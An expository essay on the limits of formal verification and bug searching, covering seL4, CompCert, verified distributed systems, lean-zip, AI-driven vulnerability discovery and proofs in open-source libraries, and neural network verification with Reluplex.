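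The proofs now exceed a million lines and are still growing. In 2026 the engineering firm Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the last of the security proofs for that platform (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*). Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V processors for a version of the kernel that guarantees critical tasks their share of processing time. No proof yet covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once, as most computers now do. Even so, the carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

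### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base of seL4 is small enough to list. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives these main items:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly language (on Arm) are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and give direct access to the hardware.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and its table of recent address translations.
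- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a proper initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.

The proof also makes the subtler assumption that the memory the kernel uses is stable, although the kernel accesses it through translation hardware that the kernel itself controls. The developers identified the conditions that make this assumption safe and proved them, but no tool checks that the list of conditions is complete. The proof therefore depends here on the developers' careful thought, and the foundation openly asks readers to trust them.

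Any assumption on the list could be false even if the proof contains no error. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. That assumption is certainly false, because the model leaves out time.

Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, shows why this omission matters. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but any data those instructions fetched stay in the cache. An attacker can make the processor run instructions early that read a secret and then fetch a memory location that depends on the secret. The attacker then times a read of each possible location. The fastest read shows which location was already in the cache, and this reveals the secret.

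Spectre reveals secrets through how long memory reads take, which seL4's model leaves out. A read that takes four cycles and one that takes four hundred are the same in the model, so the theorem that secrets do not leak is true of the model even though the attack works on the real machine. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala uses Spectre and the related attack Meltdown as examples of behaviour that specifications had left out until it became critical for security. He proposes including time in the models and proving hardware and software correct together.

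seL4's developers responded first with ordinary engineering. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) announced defences against both attacks on Intel-type processors three months after the disclosure. A proof is taking longer. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, was still reporting on preparatory work in June 2026.

In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe (2026) points out that a kernel can behave exactly as specified and still respond too late. A brake controller, for example, has failed if it computes the right answer a second late. In 2011 seL4 had a separate analysis that gave an upper limit on how long each operation could take. It lapsed when the figures it needed for newer processors were no longer available, and researchers are now rebuilding it for RISC-V.

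### Crashes in verified configurations

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. In that time, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the parts the proofs assume are correct.

Some of those defects were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) describes a bug present in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority could connect a block of memory to a page table, disconnect the table, and then have the kernel clean the cache for that block. The kernel did not check whether the block was still connected, so it tried to access an address that no longer pointed to any memory, and the whole system crashed.

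The crash affected verified configurations because correct cache maintenance is one of the proofs' assumptions. The configurations at risk were those running without special support for virtual machines. They include the type with the fullest set of proofs, including the proof about compiled code. In March, Heiser had noted that users still have to trust the proof's assumptions, then written that verification rules out kernel crashes. Both remarks were accurate, but a reader who remembered only the second would have been badly misled.

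The same release fixed two other security problems. In one, the kernel failed to keep a processor register separate when it switched threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. This problem also affected verified configurations, because thread switching relies partly on assembly code that the proofs assume is correct. The other problem was worse but affected only an unverified configuration, in which a malicious program on an Intel-type processor could make the kernel run arbitrary code.

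Earlier releases show a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) reported two crashes in unverified configurations and a cache fault that left old data visible after the kernel had cleared it. One of the crashes also involved cache maintenance, on 64-bit Arm, and the related bug on 32-bit Arm was fixed two years later. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reported a fix for a crash that had existed since version 4 in the unverified code for virtual machines on Intel-type processors.

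The 2025 release also contains a more unusual defect. When a program that manages a virtual machine changed certain timer settings, the kernel could later undo the change. Ryan Barry found this while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. The July 2024 release had already added a configuration for functional correctness on that platform. If the functional correctness proof covered this behaviour, the abstract specification must have allowed the kernel to undo the change, and the C code followed it. The fault might instead lie in the hardware operations that the proof assumes. Either way, work on the integrity proof exposed a problem that the functional correctness proof had not.

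### Random programs for compilers

The record of seL4 comes mostly from its own developers. The best early example of an outside test of a proved program is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a 2011 study by Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah.

Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. It avoids everything that the C standard leaves undefined, so a program should print the same result with any correct compiler. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested had some.

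One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had written along with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. At the time, the proof did not cover the front end, which converted the C that programmers write into a simpler language. Csmith found six bugs there that silently produced wrong code. One concerned the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1. The front end treated both sides as unsigned integers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false, and the rest of the compiler faithfully translated this error.

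Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. Some of its instructions have a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert produced an instruction with a distance of −44,432. The model placed no limit on the field, so the proof went through. (The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the error at least did no silent harm.)

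Csmith found no bugs in the middle part of the compiler, which optimises the program and which the proof covers. According to a passage the seL4 Foundation quotes from the study, CompCert had none of the middle-part bugs found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, after Leroy had extended the proof and fixed the reported bugs, Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, even with about six years of processor time.

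This is good evidence because the same people, using the same search, found bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why they found no bugs in the part where all the other compilers had them.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must keep their data consistent even when machines fail. The protocols for doing this are hard to get right. By 2016, researchers had produced at least three implementations with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington, where Verdi was also developed, examined all three in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017).

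"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three such systems, found by reading the code and testing the running systems. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers, and others meant that a successful verification check no longer guaranteed what it was supposed to. None was in the proved protocols.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the study calls the shim layer, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, the proofs assume that a server that restarts can recover its saved state, but in Verdi, a crash at the wrong moment during saving could destroy that state. The other five bugs were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers then built a toolkit to test the assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ordinary tests could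 therefore have found most of the bugs if anyone had tested what the proofs didn't cover.

### One weekend with lean-zip

By 2026, AI could both write the proofs and search for bugs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In April, a researcher had another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, attack lean-zip over a weekend and described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!).

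The researcher first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn the program was supposed to be bug-free and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including the routines that unpack ZIP and other archives. It used builds that report invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks against zlib. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found four inputs that caused crashes, which revealed two bugs. It found no memory faults in the application code.

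The less serious bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip allocated that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, including 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This is the same kind of error as the midpoint bug, and it was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

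Only the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes cause the sum to wrap. If the fuzzers had drawn sizes evenly at random, they would have needed about 16 million years at the same speed to hit one, but attackers and good fuzzers try extreme values on purpose.

The two bugs were also connected, since the archive reader passed the oversized number to the runtime without checking it. Proving that the reader rejects impossible sizes would have prevented this, but the runtime bug would have remained and could still have affected other Lean programs.

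The 105 million executions without a memory fault support the proofs less than it may seem. The main theorem states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. It does not cover malicious files that no compressor produced, and the fuzzers mainly tested such files. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, although lean-zip has further proofs about its compression format. The agent, which did not know about the theorems, attributed the clean result to the safety features of the Lean language. An unproved compression program written in Lean might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

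### Where the bugs were

A bug in or around a proved program can be in one of four places. It may be in an unproved part that the theorem doesn't cover, in which case the theorem still holds. It may be in the trusted base, where it makes one of the theorem's assumptions false. It may be in the specification, so that the program meets the specification but does the wrong thing. Or it may be in the proved code, contrary to what was proved. The table sorts by location the bugs from the three searches and the defects that seL4's releases 13, 14 and 16 list as relevant to security.

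| | Unproved part | Trusted base, apart from proof tools | Specification or proof tools | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| lean-zip, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| seL4, 2024 to 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 5 | 0 |

(Proof tools belong to the trusted base. They share a column with specifications here because those five bugs concern what was verified and how, whereas the others concern the surroundings in which the program runs. The CompCert row leaves out a handful of crashes of the compiler itself, and the seL4 row leaves out the timer defect.)

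The researcher who tested lean-zip concluded that verification "works where it is applied", and none of the 33 bugs contradicts that. But the last column was almost bound to be empty, because anyone who sees proved code misbehave will look for a false assumption or a poor specification and enter the bug in one of the other columns. The zero shows that the proof checkers worked, which few people had doubted.

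Comparisons are better evidence of whether proof reduces failures. Csmith provided one, and seL4 provides another because largely the same developers write its verified and unverified code. By Heiser's rule of thumb, the roughly 10,000 verified lines should contain 10 to 30 bugs, but nobody has reported one in over 15 years. The unverified configurations, which the foundation believes are still better than normal software, have had several critical bugs in the past three years. The verified code is probably also the most heavily used and reviewed, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

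Users often can't tell where verification has been applied. The lean-zip researcher, who knows formal verification well, wrote that only verified code was left after the theorems and other material had been removed. But that code included the archive reader, which no theorem had ever covered. Owners of a verified seL4 configuration could likewise have assumed that cache maintenance was verified, even though the foundation had published it as an assumption of the proofs.

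More than half of the bugs in the table were failures of this kind of assumption. A proof can make such bugs easier to find, because searchers can start from its assumptions. The seL4 developers did this systematically for release 17.0.0, which followed in the second half of 2026, by auditing the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation reports that the audit led to further security fixes and thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

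## Open-source libraries in 2026: years of testing, a stronger searcher, then proofs

Hardly any widely used software has a proof like seL4's. Phones, browsers and servers depend on open-source libraries, collections of code that anyone may read and reuse. People trust these libraries mostly because of long searches for bugs. Volunteers and professionals have reviewed the code for years, and fuzzers run it continuously, many of them through OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that covers about a thousand or more projects.

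On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that searched this code for bugs much better than earlier tools had. Anthropic at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Running a stronger search on code that has passed weaker ones shows how far the earlier clean results could be trusted.

### Two old bugs

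For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Claude Mythos Preview, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test each guess. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

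One of the bugs had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When a computer sends data over the internet, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, so the sender resends only what is missing. Suppose the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD then keeps a list with one gap, bytes 11 to 14. If a new acknowledgement fills the gap, OpenBSD deletes the gap from the list. If an acknowledgement starts beyond byte 20, OpenBSD attaches a new gap to the last one on the list. A single acknowledgement that did both would crash the machine, because the deletion leaves nothing to attach the new gap to. Such an acknowledgement looks impossible, since it would have to start both at or before byte 11 and after byte 20.

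But OpenBSD stores these positions as 32-bit numbers. It treated a as coming before b if a − b, as a signed 32-bit integer, was negative, which works only if a and b are less than 2³¹ apart. It also didn't check where an acknowledged range started. An attacker could therefore claim a range starting at 2,147,483,666. Subtracting 11 from this gives a number too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so it wraps round to a negative one and the range appears to start before byte 11. Subtracting 2,147,483,666 from 20 also gives a negative number, so the range appears to start after byte 20. In this example, only ten of the 4.3 billion possible starting positions meet both conditions.

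The other bug was in FFmpeg, which processes video for most browsers, apps and streaming services and is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. In the common H.264 format, each video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. Each entry has 16 bits, and FFmpeg uses the largest possible value, 65,535, to mean that no slice owns the block. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a neighbouring block that doesn't exist as part of this slice, and writes outside the memory it should use. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical, because it would be hard to exploit. The ambiguous use of 65,535 dates from 2003, and a 2010 revision of the code made it dangerous.

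Anthropic says automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If we treat those runs as independent, the 3/T bound supports the claim that the line fails less than once in about 1.7 million runs on inputs like those in the tests. That claim may still be true, because ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But it doesn't cover a frame that someone built to make the line fail.

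The OpenBSD search that found the 27-year-old bug took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

Carlini and colleagues also compared three Claude models on the same code. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library) in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the crashes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both only months old, each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the next and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anyone who had relied on a clean result from Opus 4.6 would have had to reconsider within weeks.

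What a search finds depends on the method as well as the searcher. Anthropic describes how Claude looked for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and similar files. Claude tried fuzzing and then analysed the code, but found nothing significant. Then it read the project's history of changes, noticed an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It soon produced a file that crashed GhostScript. If Claude had stopped after the first two methods, it could truthfully have reported that both had found nothing significant.

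### How much outsiders confirmed

A language model can produce any number of plausible bug reports, so independent review matters. According to Anthropic's published running count (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November. Six outside firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009.

The 94 per cent confirmation rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software security company, analysed the May figures and warned that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone else had already reported, and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because programs seldom reach the faulty code. But even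 if every unreviewed candidate were a false alarm, earlier searchers would still have missed thousands of real flaws.

Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. Of those reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, though a slow one. Its partners in Project Glasswing claim to have found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of the partners and deserves less weight than a public fix.

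The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its bug reports. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of cases. Echo later examined 27 published flaws with official catalogue numbers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scorers and the maintainers assessed them. The ratings differed on 14 of the 27 flaws, and Mythos had rated 13 of those too high.

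The two samples differ, but another possible explanation is that the contractors and the maintainers knew different things. In Temporal Server, a program that manages long-running tasks, Mythos described a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' work. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, while an outside security firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. How much a flaw matters depends on how people install and use the program, which the source code doesn't show.

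Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates in May were estimated to be high or critical. After review, the number of Echo's 27 flaws with those ratings fell from 23 to 17. If the 6,202 fell by the same proportion, about 4,600 would still be rated high or critical.

### Curl and the critics

Mythos found only one flaw, of low severity, in curl, which a vast number of programs use to transfer data. Perhaps curl's developers and testers had left little to find, or perhaps Mythos missed what was there. This result alone can't show which. But Mythos had found old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so its failure to find worse in curl is better evidence that curl has few serious flaws than another year of fuzzing with little found would have been.

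Some critics doubt that the model deserves credit for the flaws it found. One of Anthropic's main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take control of a machine over a network. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* traces the faulty code to the University of Michigan. MIT used the code and fixed it in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the unfixed version a year later. The blog argues that the model had the 2007 fix in its training data and simply retrieved it.

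That is plausible, and it weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that a bug nobody knew about can't have been in the training data. A bug that is unknown in one program may be well documented in a related one. This matters for predicting how well Mythos would do on code that has no related programs. It barely improves the record of the earlier searches, because the fix had been public for over 18 years and no reviewer had applied it to FreeBSD.

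flyingpenguin (2026) also reports that eight out of eight models with freely available weights reproduced one of Anthropic's detections, and that Cisco got results that did not depend on Mythos when it ran six models over 1.8 billion lines of code. Reproducing a find is easier if the tester already knows which code to show the model. If cheap models really can find these bugs unaided, then years of review and fuzzing had given even less assurance than the Mythos results suggest.

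The security company Xint gives more credit to people, noting that 21 researchers with deep expertise chose the target projects and designed the search. The strength of a search therefore depends on the model, people, method and budget together, and a report that a search found nothing should describe all four.

The same blog complained that nobody could reproduce Anthropic's results because Anthropic had not published the necessary steps. Anthropic can't publish details of flaws that attackers could still use. Instead it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full text. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. Until then, readers can't judge the findings.

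### Twenty-one known bugs

Researchers can measure how well a searcher finds bugs by giving it code with known bugs, without pointing them out, and counting how many it finds. Anthropic did this with 21 logic bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing, as when a compression program returns the wrong data. The 21 bugs came from a database, an image decoder and two compression libraries, and became public between 2016 and 2026.

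The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, the source code from before the fix. In half the trials they also supplied the rule that the program broke. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired programs behaved differently. The model had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt.

The researchers compared four methods. In code review, the model read the code and tested its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code obeys its rules, with no proof checker to catch mistakes. In the other two, it directed a conventional tool, either a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine. The latter treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each path.

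| Bugs found, out of 21 | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |

(In the symbolic execution trials with the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two.)

The difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the rule could not. Informal proof missed 13 bugs without the rule and none with it, so in those 13 cases the model could find the bug by reasoning once it was told what to check. Bentley's argument about binary search also failed because it lacked one rule. Fuzzing gained almost nothing from the rule. A fuzzer detects crashes without help, but to detect a wrong answer it needs a program that checks for one, and it still has to happen to generate a suitable input.

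The results with the rule overstate how much a specification would help in practice. The researchers knew which rule each program had broken and supplied only that one. A full specification may contain hundreds of rules, and a reviewer has to check all of them without knowing whether any is broken.

The model might also have remembered some of the bugs. To check, the researchers asked nine models about each bug without showing them the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs published through 2024, but at most one of the eleven published after that. Mythos 5.2, the best at code review without the rule, found 15 of the 21 bugs: ten of the twelve that at least one model had recognised (83 per cent) and five of the nine that none had (56 per cent).

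Memory may account for some of that difference, but those twelve bugs also seem to have been easier. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21, but found four of the twelve and only one of the nine. With numbers this small, neither comparison is conclusive. Memory can't explain why the best model found five of the nine unrecognised bugs while Sonnet 4.5, an older model using the same method, found none.

The benchmark lets us estimate what a clean search is worth. Suppose a program is equally likely to contain one logic bug of this sort or none, and a search finds such a bug with probability q if it is there. By Bayes' rule,

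P(no bug after a clean search) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)).

Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by code review without the rule, so q is about 0.05, and a clean search raises the probability of no bug from 50 to only 51 per cent. A clean search raises it to 68 per cent with Mythos 5 and 78 per cent with Mythos 5.2. All three models would report the same result, that they reviewed the code and found nothing. These percentages are probably too high for real use, because all 21 bugs had already been found by somebody, and those still hidden are likely to be harder to find. Real programs also tend to have more than one bug. While working on the benchmark, the models came across 316 other bugs in the same old versions, 127 of which Anthropic was still reporting to maintainers.

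The model also used informal proofs to find new bugs in programs meant to keep other programs safe. It found more than 100 in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel. It also found several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a language whose rules are supposed to prevent many memory errors. Nobody had proved the compiler correct, and in one case it accepted code that followed all the rules for safe Rust but still read memory the program had already freed.

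### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Years of fuzzing had produced thousands of small tests, each with a rule that the tested code should obey. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, to turn such tests into proofs. Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries do not crash under stated conditions.

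A fuzz test is a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to a library, for instance as an image to decode. A fuzzer runs the test on one string after another and watches for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, the new method automatically converts each test into a formal specification, and Claude then has to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. In terms of a coverage guarantee, X contains every string of bytes up to that size, and P is the property that the test runs on x without crashing. The number of strings in X has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of them.

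Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Language models often produce convincing arguments with a false step in the middle. Rocq's proof checker rejects these because it verifies every step.

The proofs are far too long for people to check by reading. They total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. According to OpenNET, a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. Machine-written proofs are probably wordier than human ones, so the comparison exaggerates the saving, but no team would have attempted this by hand. Anthropic expects the cost to fall further as models improve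 and reuse earlier proofs.

### What the attempt exposed

As with seL4, attempting the proofs also exposed bugs, including hundreds that fuzzing had missed. Claude prepared fixes and proved the repaired programs correct. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists several of the bugs. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory. Another program read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of file operations.

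A bug in an image decoder could be triggered only by an input of about 64 megabytes, with more than two gigabytes of memory available. Fuzzers mostly use small inputs because they run quickly, so ordinary tests would have passed however many were run, as with the midpoint bug. The input was close to the proof's limit of 64 megabytes. If the specification had stopped at 32 megabytes, there could have been a valid proof of the faulty program.

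Outsiders have recorded at least one of the bugs. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Evidence from another project also suggests that attempting a proof reveals mistakes that models miss. Developers working on the Monad blockchain report on category.xyz that they used Rocq to check a rule about whether users could pay their fees. Within a few weeks, they found a mistake in the design, before anyone had begun to program it.

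### What the theorems cover

The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V processors, so unlike seL4's 2009 proof, they do not assume that the compiler is correct. But they do not apply to a library compiled for the Arm or Intel-type processors in most phones and computers, because its instructions are different. Every new version of a library also needs a new proof, as does the same version if a different compiler produces different instructions.

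Each program must also run as a single thread and be statically linked, with all the library code it uses in one file. Many real applications run several threads at once, and a library that is safe in one thread can fail when two threads change the same data. The proofs also use a formal model of Linux, which may leave out something the real system does.

The theorems cover only what the fuzz test does, so they don't cover any library function that the test never calls. A decoder that turned every photograph upside down without crashing would still meet the specification. One bug found during the work let a program get round a restriction on loading files, which need not cause a crash. Some code already has a fuller specification, though few libraries have a standard as precise as RFC 1950, which defines the zlib compression format. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's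 version of zlib follows that standard.

Anthropic built the model, took part in the project and reported the results, and Theorem was its partner, so neither counts as an outside check. This is less of a problem for the proofs than for the severity ratings, because anyone with the proof files can rerun the Rocq checker. Rerunning it doesn't establish that the specifications match the fuzz tests, or that the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate. People will have to read the specifications and models to check that, which is feasible because they are far shorter than the proofs.

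If they are right, the assurance for these 239 entry points no longer depends on how strong the searcher is. A model much stronger than Mythos would still find no input of up to 64 megabytes that crashes the compiled program under the stated conditions. It would have to look elsewhere, such as in the trusted base, where To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! found the overflow beneath lean-zip. It could also search the large amount of unproved code, since the 239 entry points are only about 3 per cent of the 7,000 on which Carlini and colleagues compared their models.

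## Neural networks: proofs for a collision-avoidance system, and a Go program beaten after self-play

A proof that a program never crashes would tell us little about a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it can do that without crashing and still give terrible answers. The answers depend on the network's parameters, thousands to billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can tell by reading these numbers how the network will treat a new input, so a designer who wants a coverage guarantee has to prove something about the outputs for every input in some class.

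### Covering every input of a small network

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the result. A very common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

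Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. Testing a million values of x would still leave gaps between them. A verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, can work with whole intervals instead. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h₁ is between 0 and 1. h₂ is also between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound holds for every x in the interval, but it is too weak to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

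The bound is too high because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. The neuron h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ only when x is 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating, although they work well in practice.

The verifier can improve the bound by splitting the range at 0.5. For x up to 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from 0.5 upwards, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. These two cases cover every x, which proves the property.

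The true maximum of y is 1. A verifier that keeps halving the piece with the highest bound needs seven splits to prove that y never exceeds 1.01, and no number of splits will bring the bound down to exactly 1. Splitting on whether the neuron h₁ is active works better. When h₁ is inactive, y = 1 − x, and when it is active, y = x. Both are straight lines, so each peaks at one end of its range, where y = 1. The other neuron needs no split because 1 − x is never negative here.

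This also shows why large networks are hard to verify. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Two neurons have four, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bounds often show whether a neuron is active without a split, as they did for h₂. But in a deep network, each layer's bounds start from the overestimates for the layer before, so they get looser and rule out fewer splits. Splitting the inputs can also produce too many cases to check. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values in a tiny photograph gives more than 10⁹²⁴. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case.

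### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

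Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

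Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had failed in none of them, the 3/T bound would still allow up to two failures per million encounters.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that breaks a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex starts by assigning each neuron a value, though these values may violate some of the ReLUs, and repairs the violations one at a time. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. If it finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they give a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often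 enough to settle all the others.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear" | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
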